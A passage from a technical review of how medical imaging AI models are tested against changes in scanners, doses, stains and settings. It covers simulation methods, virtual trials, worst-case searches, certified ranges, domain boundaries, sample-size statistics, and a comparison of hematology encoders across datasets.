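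Many developers have only finished CT images. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) used such images from 21 scans, adding random noise to simulate lower doses and averaging neighbouring slices to simulate thicker ones. A publicly available model found 57 of 126 lung nodules in the original images, 52 at a simulated quarter of the dose and 33 with 5-millimetre slices. Thicker slices reduced detection much more than lower doses in this test, but the added noise lacked the texture of noise in a real low-dose scan, so the true effect of dose could be different.

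A later paper, *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026), shows that a simulated kernel change may not match a real one. Soliman ran a detector on real pairs of soft- and sharp-kernel images, each pair reconstructed from one scan. Across 155 nodules, the measured diameter changed by an average of 0.27 millimetres. A simulated kernel change, applied to scans from another collection, shifted it by about 1 millimetre. However, the real change altered the fine texture of the image about eight times as much as the simulated one. Because the simulation changed diameter too much and texture too little, adjusting its strength alone would not make it realistic. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two collections.

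The simulation predicted which outputs would change. Noise lowered the detector's confidence without affecting its size measurements, while a change of kernel affected only the size measurements. The real kernel pairs showed the same pattern. Even the small real change in diameter could affect care. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 millimetres crossed a size threshold used to decide on follow-up. A developer could use this kind of simulation to choose which settings to test on real scans, but not to set a numerical limit on any of them.

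Another option is to scan a phantom at several real doses. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (2025) describes a test that used artificial nodules in a chest phantom and varied the dose, kernel and reconstruction algorithm. The noise in these scans is real, but the phantom doesn't breathe and has much less varied anatomy than a group of patients.

### Calculating an MRI scan with different timings

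MRI has no direct equivalent of dose or kernel, but operators can change several timings, and hospitals often choose different ones for the same type of scan. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery*, studied FLAIR, a brain scan that suppresses the signal from fluid so that nearby lesions stand out. The scanner first uses a radio pulse to invert the magnetisation of hydrogen nuclei in the tissue. It waits until the signal from fluid is close to zero, then produces an echo from the other tissues and records it. The signal from one tissue is

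s = ρ × [1 − 2e^(−TI/T₁) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T₁)] × e^(−TE/T₂)

where:

- ρ is the density of hydrogen nuclei that contribute to the signal
- T₁ is the time constant with which the tissue's magnetisation recovers
- T₂ is the time constant with which its signal decays
- TI, the inversion time, is the wait after the first pulse
- TE, the echo time, is the delay before the scanner records the echo
- TR, the repetition time, is the interval before the sequence starts again
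- TE_last is the time of the last echo, which the team approximated as twice TE.

Suppose an operator raises the echo time from 84 to 150 milliseconds and keeps TI at 2,900 and TR at 9,000. Posselt and colleagues measured average values of T₁ = 999 and T₂ = 94 milliseconds in white matter. The part in square brackets is then 0.890 at both echo times. The last factor falls from e^(−84/94) = 0.409 to e^(−150/94) = 0.203, so with ρ set to 1 the signal falls from 0.364 to 0.181. Now take an invented lesion with the same ρ and T₁ but a T₂ of 140 milliseconds:

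| Echo time | White matter | Lesion | Lesion ÷ white matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 ms | 0.364 | 0.489 | 1.34 |
| 150 ms | 0.181 | 0.305 | 1.69 |

Both tissues become darker, but the lesion goes from 34% brighter than its surroundings to 69% brighter, which no overall brightness adjustment could reproduce.

To simulate a complete scan, the team estimated how much of each point in a real image was white matter, grey matter, fluid or lesion. They calculated the signal from each tissue, added the signals in those proportions, and restored the noise and fine texture of the original. The anatomy stayed the same, so the experts' outlines of the lesions remained valid.

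Two networks, nnU-Net and SegResNet, had to outline multiple sclerosis lesions. The team used scans of 20 patients to simulate all 49 combinations of seven echo times and seven inversion times. On the original scans, the average F1 score was only 0.61 for nnU-Net and 0.44 for SegResNet, and newer networks might do better. A quadratic formula explained more than 98% of the variation in each network's 49 scores.

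Posselt and colleagues conclude that echo time had more influence than inversion time, because its coefficients in the formula were larger. But those coefficients give the effect per millisecond, and the inversion times covered a range of 700 milliseconds, compared with 66 for the echo times. Putting the settings into the formula for nnU-Net gives a different picture:

| Echo time | Inversion time | F1 score from the formula |
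|---|---|---|
| 140 ms | 2,800 ms | 0.64 |
| 84 ms | 2,800 ms | 0.33 |
| 140 ms | 2,200 ms | 0.37 |
| 84 ms | 2,200 ms | 0.03 |

Over the range of settings that Posselt and colleagues found in the literature and in real scans, the two timings mattered about equally for this network. With both at their lowest values, the network would find almost nothing. The researchers took the lowest value of each timing separately, so they caution that hospitals may never use that combination.

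The team also scanned ten healthy volunteers with five real combinations of timings, and used the middle one to simulate the other four. The average simulated signal was wrong by 12% to 19% in white matter, 7% to 9% in grey matter and 22% to 75% in fluid. The researchers attribute the errors in white matter mainly to poor estimates of T₂, since an error of 1 millisecond in T₂ changes the signal by about 1%. The volunteers had no lesions, so this check could not show whether the simulation reproduces the contrast between lesions and white matter, which the networks depend on.

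The simulation also keeps the original scan's noise and movement, and does not add the movement that another patient might make. Some manufacturers' methods for speeding up a scan or shaping its radio pulses affect contrast but are not recorded in the image file, so the equation can't account for them. Posselt and colleagues think the method can give a rough idea of which timings are safe, but not a reliable score for each one.

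### Simulating the patient as well

In a virtual imaging trial, the patient is simulated too. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes how researchers create a population of digital patients, simulate scans of them, and score the result on a defined task. They know exactly where every lesion is because they put it there, and they can image the same digital patient at any number of doses.

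*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a set of about 45,000 simulated mammograms that FDA researchers made with this approach. They generated 1,200 digital breasts, compressed them as a mammography machine would, and inserted a mass into half of them. Software then simulated the path of x-ray photons through each breast to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine. The team combined five doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended level, with four breast densities, up to three mass sizes and three mass densities, which gave 150 combinations with 300 images each.

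Networks trained and tested on M-SYNTH classified each image as containing a mass or not. They generally did better with larger and denser masses, and worse in dense breasts, as doctors would expect. Performance fell at low doses, but the best results came at doses somewhat below the recommended level. Each combination had only 50 test images, so small differences between doses may be due to chance.

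A difference in performance between the dense and fatty digital breasts could also come from their size, compression or tube voltage. The dense breasts were smaller, compressed to 3.5 centimetres instead of 6, and imaged at 30 kilovolts instead of 28. The effect of dose is easier to isolate, because the team tested all five dose levels within each type of breast.

To compare the simulation with real data, the team trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. According to FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the network did worse overall but showed similar trends between the groups. The spread of pixel brightness in M-SYNTH also covered that of the real images. Neither check shows whether a lower dose has the same effect on a model's results in real and simulated mammograms. A direct test would require several exposures of the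 same women, which Sizikova and colleagues say would be unethical.

M-SYNTH contains no clusters of microcalcifications, the tiny mineral deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. It models one type of detector, and the description of the simulation does not include patient movement or a manufacturer's image processing. An update to that processing can change the outputs of a diagnostic model already in use.

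In May 2026, FDA added a successor called T-SYNTH. It contains 9,000 simulated examples of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, paired with ordinary mammograms. The researchers used it to test a detection network that locates masses. T-SYNTH varies breast density and the size and density of the mass, but its listed settings do not include dose. It is therefore useful for testing performance on different anatomy, while M-SYNTH remains more relevant for testing dose drift.

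Virtual trials of other scanners face similar limits. *Task-Based CT Protocol Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning and Virtual Imaging Trials* (2026) varied the voltage, current, kernel and pixel size of a simulated CT scanner, which required a supercomputer. It used a generic scanner and open-source reconstruction, so a hospital would still need to check the results on its own machine. *ISIT-GEN* (2025) describes a virtual trial of CTLESS, a method that corrects nuclear heart scans for radiation absorbed in the body without a CT scan. The trial tested whether CTLESS works across scanners, judging it by how reliably the corrected images revealed heart defects. The researchers created 3,537 abnormal cases from only 131 virtual patients by inserting 27 different defects into each.

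FDA publishes the mammography datasets M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH as regulatory science tools, along with digital test objects for MRI and children's CT. Aldo Badano, who directs the agency's imaging diagnostics division, said at a 2025 radiology meeting that developers use these tools voluntarily in early research, as Allyn reported. He argued that there will never be enough patient images to test every promising algorithm. But FDA says neither dataset can fully replace real patient data, and it warns in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether the tools are suitable for any specific use. A manufacturer that includes M-SYNTH results in an application must therefore justify them for its own device, and can ask FDA for feedback before submitting.

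## From drift tests to a stated boundary

A drift test gives results at separate settings, such as five stain strengths or 12 processing pipelines. A laboratory's settings will rarely match any of them exactly. Developers therefore have to pick test settings that are likely to expose failures and decide how much to claim about the settings in between.

### Searching for harmful settings

Software can help choose which processing settings to test. In Oala and colleagues' method, drift forensics, a program keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts processing settings, such as black level and denoising, to make its predictions worse. Every processing step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any setting would affect the classifier's loss, which rises as the predictions get worse. The program moves the settings slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then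 repeats the calculation from the new settings.

Without some restriction, the program could simply turn every picture black. The objective therefore includes a penalty for changing the image:

minimise λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − 𝓛(Ṽ, Y) over the new settings θ̃

V is the set of images made with the original settings, Ṽ is the set made from the same raw data with the new settings, and Y is the set of correct labels. The first term is the squared difference between the two sets of pixel values, and 𝓛 is the loss. The non-negative weight λ controls how much the pixel difference counts.

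Suppose one candidate setting gives a loss of 0.9 and a squared pixel difference of 2, while another gives a loss of 1.4 and a difference of 10. With λ = 0.1, the expression equals −0.7 for the first setting and −0.4 for the second, so the program selects the first. With λ = 0.01, the values are −0.88 and −1.30, so it selects the second, which degrades both the image and the predictions more.

Oala and colleagues ran the search for 20 passes on their blood-cell classifier, using several values of λ. Accuracy fell further with smaller λ, and fell most when the program could change every setting at once. Among the individual steps, black level and denoising were the most harmful.

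The size of the pixel change was a poor predictor of lost accuracy. In one comparison, a change in blur settings altered the images almost twice as much as a change in black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. Changes in sharpening altered the images without reducing accuracy. This is also a weakness of the objective, which measures the size of a change by pixel difference. A laboratory can't convert a value of λ into a permitted range for black level, and the program may find a harmful setting that no camera uses. A developer who wants a boundary could instead get each setting's realistic range from camera manufacturers and search within those ranges.

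The search is meant for companies that license models to laboratories. The company would run it and tell the laboratory which processing settings the laboratory can change and which it should leave alone.

If the search finds a failure and new images confirm it, the developer can exclude that setting. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence. The program follows the local slope of the loss, so it can stop at a mildly bad setting and miss a much worse one elsewhere in the range. It also maximises the average loss, which may barely change if the model fails on one rare type of cell. Starting from several settings and comparing the results with a random sample of settings would make a missed failure less likely, but wouldn't prove that none exists.

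### The worst mix of conditions

Drift forensics applies the same settings to every image. In a hospital, the mix of images may change instead, for example if pale slides become more common. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search for the mix that would do the most harm. They look for

sup E_δ[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over all δ in Δ

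where ℓ is the loss for one case, E_δ is its average after a shift of size δ, and Δ is the set of shifts that the tester considers plausible.

Suppose 20% of a laboratory's slides are pale, and a model makes errors on 15% of the pale slides and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 7%. The method describes a shift as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is here the share of pale slides. Raising the log-odds by 1.39 brings that share to 50% and the error rate to 10%. If the tester allows a change of up to 2, the worst case is 65% pale slides and an error rate of 11.5%. The tester can calculate both error rates from the original slides by giving the pale ones more weight.

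Finding the worst mix is much harder when many attributes depend on one another. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the original mix with a quadratic formula, which a computer can maximise in about a hundredth of a second. They tested this on a classifier that predicted gender from synthetic face images, with 31 adjustable numbers controlling how often attributes such as baldness and glasses occurred. The shifts it found reduced accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points, from 91.2%, compared with 2.2 points for a standard search that reweighted the images. In one example, none of 400 random shifts of the same size did as much harm as the one this method found. A developer who tests only a few random mixes could therefore underestimate the worst drop in accuracy.

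The answer depends on how large a shift the tester allows. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 to 8, the average drop in accuracy grew to 23%. The attributes must also be recorded, and few pathology datasets describe their staining in detail. More importantly, reweighting can't produce a slide paler than any in the collection, or one from a scanner that the collection lacks. Thams and colleagues warn that the test can give false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes.

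### Certified ranges

For some changes, a developer can prove that no setting within a range alters the model's answer, though each proof covers only one image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives such proofs for camera movements, such as a turn to one side.

The researchers calculate a limit on how fast each pixel's value can change as the camera turns. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.40 at 0° and 0.50 at 1°, and can change by at most 0.30 per degree. Its value between those angles can't exceed (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60. The software uses this kind of reasoning to calculate upper and lower bounds for every pixel over the whole range of angles. A second program, the verifier, then checks whether any picture within those bounds would change the network's answer.

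The certified ranges are small so far. On a standard handwritten-digit test, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of images for rotations of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible from an aircraft, they certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. The network may still be right about an uncertified image, because the bounds also include some pictures that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier sometimes runs out of time. Verification took 8 seconds on average for the digits but almost an hour and a half for a traffic-sign network.

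Other work covers changes that matter more in microscopy. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) treats ranges of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and rotation as extra layers in front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can handle them. *CC-Cert* (2021) gives probabilistic guarantees that also cover blur, scaling and combinations such as a rotation followed by a shift. A developer with an explicit data model could try the same approach on black level or gamma.

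Certification of medical models mostly works differently. According to *CalCErt* (2026), a study of certified calibration, researchers have recently begun to use randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image. The guarantee typically covers every change below some total pixel difference. This is useful against deliberate tampering, but a laboratory can't translate it into a range of stain strengths, and Oala and colleagues' results suggest that equal pixel differences can do very different amounts of harm. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that for realistic image changes, the probability of an error is a more practical measure than the worst case.

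A certificate removes the need to guess what happens between two tested settings, but only for images the developer already has. To draw any conclusion about future patients, the developer still has to count the images in a representative sample that have a correct and certified answer, and calculate a confidence bound from that count.

### Turning tested points into a region

A label can list approved devices by name, but a range of settings is harder to define because it has to include settings that no one tested. The simplest way to define the range is with a parameter box, which gives each setting its own upper and lower limit.

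The weld-inspection system mentioned earlier is a published example. It uses photographs from a Renault production line, and European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* page gives these limits:

| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" |
| Rotation of the weld | −10° to 10° |
| Shift of the piece | 5 millimetres |
| Blur | "variable", with no number |

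*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives the rotation limit as 30° in each direction. The challenge pages it cites give 10°, so a weld photographed at 20° would be inside the domain only under the first limit. The brightness limit is in lumens, which measure the light a lamp gives out, so a factory couldn't check a photograph against it without knowing how the developers calculated the number.

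Confiance AI's *FAQ* for the challenge sets the limit for brightness and blur differently, placing an image outside the domain when a person can no longer see the weld. This rule is reasonable for deciding when a photograph is useless, but it doesn't show that the model performs well up to that point. The prostate cancer detector described earlier missed almost 5% of tumour patches under a blur that pathologists would still have tolerated.

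A box also includes combinations that separate tests of each setting would miss. If the shift is up to 5 millimetres either way along one line, then brightness, rotation and shift form a box with eight corners, one of which is a dark image of a weld turned by 10° and displaced by 5 millimetres. A tester who starts in the middle and takes each setting to its two limits, leaving the others alone, gets six results, one at the centre of each face and none at a corner. Even if the model is safe everywhere between those six points, that region fills only a sixth of the box, and with five settings it would fill only 1/120.

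Kaakai and colleagues note that a real domain is often only part of the box. Some corners are infeasible, meaning they lie outside the intended use. For example, if a scanner cannot produce a perfectly sharp image of a very thick tissue section, the developer should leave that combination out of the claim. The model has to work correctly at the feasible corners.

#### Hulls and kernels

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the chosen points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Suppose a model passes on sharp images with a pale stain, sharp images with a normal stain, and somewhat blurred images with a normal stain. A box around those three points includes the corner where the stain is pale and the image is blurred. The hull is a triangle that leaves this corner out, but it still includes moderately pale, moderately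 blurred images, on which the model might also fail.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a region that follows the data more closely. Each accepted point xᵢ has an affinity, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from the point:

αᵢ(x) = exp[−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)]

The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly the score falls in each direction. The method combines the scores as

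α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and a new point belongs to the domain if α(x) is at least some threshold ζ.

In an example with one setting, the accepted stain strengths are 0.9 and 1.0, the width is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5. A strength of 0.95 has an affinity of 0.61 to each point and a combined score of 1 − 0.39² = 0.85, so it is inside the boundary. A strength of 1.10 has a combined score of 0.14, so it is outside.

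The method sets the kernel widths from the typical distance between neighbouring points. It uses held-out accepted points to set the threshold, so that the region wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar points. If the developer also supplies points that must stay outside, the method narrows the nearby kernels until the scores at those points are low enough.

Christensen and colleagues tested the kernel method on records from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, from which they had removed one region. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the points in that region. The kernel method admitted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given examples of points to exclude. But it did not beat the hull on every shape, and it left out much of the true domain where records were sparse. For the vertical part of the system, it recognised only 59% of the test points that were inside the domain.

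Most drift tests have far fewer points than the aircraft data, which had hundreds of thousands of records. In a sparse artificial test with five settings, the overlap between the kernel region and the true region was at most 3% with the default widths but reached 59% with different widths. With only 16 tested settings, the boundary would depend mainly on such choices.

The region also shows where data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. If a laboratory has thousands of badly stained slides, the method will place bad staining inside the domain. The developer of a diagnostic model should therefore supply only the settings that met the performance floor as accepted points, and the failed settings as exclusions.

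#### Adding probabilities

None of these shapes reflects how often each condition occurs. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) divides a domain into classes and gives each a probability. The example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

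A laboratory could use the same arithmetic to turn results for each scanner and stain into an expected sensitivity for its own slides. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the domain into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. The modeller specifies how common each condition is and roughly how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination.

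A low probability does not make a dangerous condition acceptable. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin but still meets its target on average, and argues that the system must meet the target for each group separately. The same should apply to scanners, because a patient whose slide is scanned on the worst one does not benefit from how well the others perform.

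A box is probably the best starting shape for most diagnostic models, because a laboratory can compare each of its settings with the limits. If a combination of settings fails, the developer can cut it out and describe the remaining region as two or three smaller boxes.

### How many cases each setting needs

Suppose the floor is 90% sensitivity and a model detects 95 of 100 diseased cases. The table shows three common ways to calculate a lower bound on sensitivity for this result and for the same proportion in a larger test.

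| Cases detected | One-sided Wilson bound, 95% | One-sided exact bound, 95% | Lower end of two-sided 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| 380 of 400 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% |

With 100 cases, the setting passes by the first method and fails by the other two, so a developer who picks the method after seeing the results can choose whether the setting passes. With 400 cases, it passes by all three.

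Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the model's expected rate. Let α be the accepted chance of rejecting the model if its rate really is p, and β the accepted chance of approving it if its rate is p₀. The number of cases needed is

n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

where z is the corresponding value from the normal distribution. With p₀ = 10%, α = 20% and β = 5%, the formula gives these approximate sizes:

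| Model's true sensitivity | Diseased cases needed |
|---|---|
| 97% | 83 |
| 95% | 184 |
| 92% | 1,303 |

A setting near the edge of the domain needs many more cases than one in the middle, because performance there is close to the floor. Developers often test the reference setting most thoroughly instead. It can also be hard to find enough diseased cases. The first version of the welding dataset had 22,851 images but only 500 defective welds, according to Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* page.

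These calculations assume independent cases. Suppose the 400 images are 20 from each of 20 patients, and results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, so they provide about as much information as 83 images from separate patients. Reusing the same patients at every setting is still a good way to compare settings, but if the sample contains unusually easy cases, every setting will look too safe.

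### Testing combinations

Five settings with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each one on 400 diseased cases would take 409,600 images, not counting healthy cases.

A covering design tests a small selection of combinations that still includes every pair of levels for any two settings. For five settings with four levels each, 16 runs are enough. In the design below, the row gives the level of stain and the column the level of blur. The three digits in each cell give the levels of section thickness, lamp brightness and compression, in that order. Level 1 is normal and level 4 is the most extreme.

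| | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 | Blur 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| Stain 2 | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| Stain 3 | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| Stain 4 | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

Each combination of levels for any two settings appears in exactly one run. With 400 diseased cases per run, the test needs 6,400 images.

The design covers only a quarter of the combinations of three levels. If the model fails when stain, blur and compression are all at level 4, this test will miss the failure, because the only run with stain and blur both at level 4 has compression at level 2. A 64-run design can cover every combination of three levels but still leaves out most combinations of four. A developer who has reason to suspect a particular combination, for example from drift forensics or knowledge of the scanner, should add it to the design.

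When a run fails, the cause could be one setting or any of the ten pairs of settings in that run, so the developer needs further tests to find it. The design is good for finding failures, but the average over its 16 runs doesn't estimate performance in a hospital, because extreme levels are as common in the design as normal ones. This is Wiesbrock's objection to combinatorial testing. Estimating everyday performance requires a sample with a realistic mix of levels, or results reweighted to match one.

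### Passing by chance

A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of approving a setting whose true sensitivity is at the floor or just below it. If 16 such settings are each tested on different patients, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of settings, which gives 5% / 16 = 0.31% for each. The Wilson bound for 380 of 400 then falls from 92.9% to 91.1% and still passes. For 95 of 100, it falls to 85.3%. The correction is valid even if the developer tests every setting on the same patients.

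A developer who commits in advance to claiming all 16 settings or none doesn't need to correct for the number of settings tested. That claim can be wrong only if at least one setting is below the floor, and that setting has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good model can easily fail. If each setting has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, all 16 will pass only 3% of the time. Most developers will want to keep the settings that pass and drop the rest, and they should correct for every setting tested, including those they drop.

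As with scanners, a good overall figure can hide a poor result for one disease. A model that detects 380 of 400 abnormal samples may still miss 12 of the 40 with a rare disease. Drift may also reduce detection of some diseases more than others, as the stress test on prostate tissue suggested for small and low-grade tumours.

Sensitivity is difficult to check for small classes. The Raw-Microscopy dataset has only eight band neutrophils, a type of immature white cell. If a model classified all eight correctly, the exact 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be 69%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% takes at least 29 cases with no errors. For a disease with fewer cases, the developer can look for more patients or state that the evidence doesn't support a claim of 90% sensitivity.

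### Who chooses the floor

No statistical method can determine whether 90% sensitivity is good enough. If 10,000 people are screened for a disease that 1% of them have, a model with 90% sensitivity misses ten of the 100 patients, and one with 95% sensitivity misses five.

The choice of floor also affects the size of the domain. If the lower confidence limit for sensitivity must meet the floor, a setting at which the model detects 380 of 400 cases passes a floor of 90% but narrowly fails one of 93%. Raising the floor doesn't always make patients safer. If human readers in a laboratory detect 88% of cases, rejecting a model that detects 91% could lead to more missed disease and longer waits.

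The welding developers had an easier decision because the consequences were clearer. Passing a defective weld was the most serious error, and some welds were more critical than others. When the system is uncertain or the image is outside the domain, it returns "unknown" and a person inspects the weld. Extra inspections take time, so the developers could weigh that time against the consequences of a missed defect.

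In medicine, the manufacturer usually proposes the floor and the regulator decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The manufacturer benefits from a low floor because it makes the domain larger and the product easier to sell. Clinicians and patients should therefore help to set the floor before anyone sees the test results. A hospital can ask for a higher floor than the manufacturer's if it can see the results for each setting and recalculate the domain. Wiesbrock suggests putting the customer's description of the domain and the required performance in the same document, so that the percentage refers to an agreed mix of conditions.

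### A sample domain statement

The statement below is for a hypothetical classifier that flags blood smears containing abnormal white cells. Its developer tested it at 12 combinations of stain and focus, plus four settings halfway between them, using smears from the same 800 adults each time. The classifier failed at one of the 12 combinations.

| Part of the statement | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
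| Model | Version 2.1, with its cut-off score fixed | The developer made no changes after the test began |
| Patients | Adults | 400 with abnormal cells and 400 without, one smear each, from four laboratories |
| Floor | 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity at every setting | Haematologists, laboratory staff and patients agreed on the floor before the test |
| Calculation | One-sided Wilson bound, 95% confidence overall | Bonferroni correction for all 16 settings |
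| Equipment | Scanner A, software 5.2, 40× lens, JPEG quality 80 | Three machines, all with lamps used for less than 500 hours |
| Stain 0.9 to 1.1 times the reference | Focus error up to 1 micrometre | Lowest sensitivity 378 of 400 (bound 90.5%); lowest specificity 344 of 400 (bound 80.6%) |
| Stain from 0.8 to below 0.9 | Focus error up to 0.5 micrometres | Lowest sensitivity 381 of 400; lowest specificity 349 of 400 |
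| Excluded combination | Stain below 0.9 with focus error above 0.5 micrometres | Sensitivity 352 of 400 at a stain of 0.8 and an error of 1 micrometre |
| Leukaemic blasts | 90% sensitivity at every included setting | Lowest result 118 of 120 (bound 91.3%) |
| Lymphoma cells | No claim | Only 14 patients |
| Not tested | Children, other scanners, older lamps, other compression settings | None |
| Outside the domain | A specialist reads the smear without the model's result | The laboratory measures stain on a daily control smear and focus on every image |

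A smear with a stain strength of 0.85 and a focus error of 0.7 micrometres is outside this domain, although either value would be acceptable if the other were better. The developer tested only one point in the excluded region, and the model might perform well in part of it. To include that part, the developer would have to test the model there on enough smears to meet the same floor.

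## Why results may not hold beyond the tested conditions

The sample statement for the blood-smear classifier does not cover lamps used for more than 500 hours. A laboratory whose lamp has run for 900 hours can wait for a new test, or it can argue from the existing results that the classifier will probably still work. The assumption needed for that argument depends on how the laboratory's images differ from the tested ones.

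### Four kinds of extrapolation

| How the new images differ | Example | Assumption that would justify a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A value lies outside the tested range | Stain strength of 0.7, when the test stopped at 0.8 | Performance falls no faster than a known rate |
| The combination is new | A pale stain with blur, when the test varied one at a time | The two effects add up on a stated scale |
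| They differ in a factor that nobody varied | An old lamp, when every test used a new one | The factor has no effect, or the test sampled it as it occurs in use |
| The simulation left out part of the real change | A new stain and scanner, when the test simulated only the stain | The missing part has no effect, or one of known size |

To extend the domain beyond the tested range, the developer needs a limit on how quickly performance can fall. Suppose the lower bound on sensitivity is 94% at a stain strength of 0.8, and the floor is 90%. If sensitivity can't fall by more than 5 percentage points for each step of 0.1, the developer can extend the domain to 0.72. This rate is hard to know, because a slope measured between 0.8 and 1.2 may not continue below 0.8. The prostate cancer detector described earlier tolerated JPEG compression well up to a point, then suddenly got much worse. A weaker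 assumption, that performance only falls as the stain moves away from normal, lets the developer include the strengths between two tested values that met the floor, but it doesn't establish how far performance falls at 0.7.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use a more formal version of the same idea to derive an upper limit on a classifier's error rate at a new hospital. They assume that an image would have the same diagnosis at both hospitals, that the two hospitals' images lie within a stated distance of each other, and that the classifier's output changes by at most a fixed amount for a given change in the image. The limit rises as the distance grows, and nobody can measure the distance without images from the new hospital.

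To predict sensitivity under an untested combination of conditions, the developer has to choose a scale on which the separate effects add up. Suppose sensitivity is 95% on normal slides, 90% on pale ones and 90% on blurred ones. If the losses add in percentage points, sensitivity on pale, blurred slides is 85%. If they add in log-odds, it is 81%. With a minimum of 83%, the combination would pass on the first scale and fail on the second, and the actual sensitivity could be far below both predictions. In the CT experiment by Yadav and colleagues, adding the separate losses from a sharp kernel and a lower dose predicts an agreement of 0.47 between texture measurements, but the actual figure was 0.09. Even with a covering design, predictions for most combinations of three or more settings would depend on an assumption about how effects add up.

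A factor that nobody varied is harder to reason about because the developer may not know it exists. Such a factor may explain why Lin and colleagues' network failed on a later batch of slides from the same laboratory. Random sampling offers some protection. If the test uses lamps chosen at random from working laboratories, the average result includes the effect of lamp age, even if nobody records the lamps' ages. But the average wouldn't show how the model performs with the oldest lamps.

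With a simulation, the developer can check the assumption on a small number of real pairs, as Soliman did for CT kernels.

### Fifteen encoders and four sets of blood cells

Moving to another laboratory usually involves several of these problems at once, as in the experiment in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026). The paper compares 15 frozen encoders, which are pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. Each encoder turns an image into an embedding, from which a small classifier learns to identify the cell. Some encoders were pretrained on images of blood cells, some on tissue and some on everyday pictures.

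The classifiers sorted white blood cells into five types. They learned from the Acevedo dataset, which has 10,298 images of these types from a CellaVision DM96 machine. Sharma and Tapadiva then tested them, without further training, on three other public datasets: Matek, from an M8 scanner; MLL23, from a Metafer scanner; and Raabin, from a smartphone and an Olympus microscope. The table gives the macro-F1 for six of the encoders. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the five cell types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

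| Encoder | Main training images | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday pictures | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
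| Phikon | Tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

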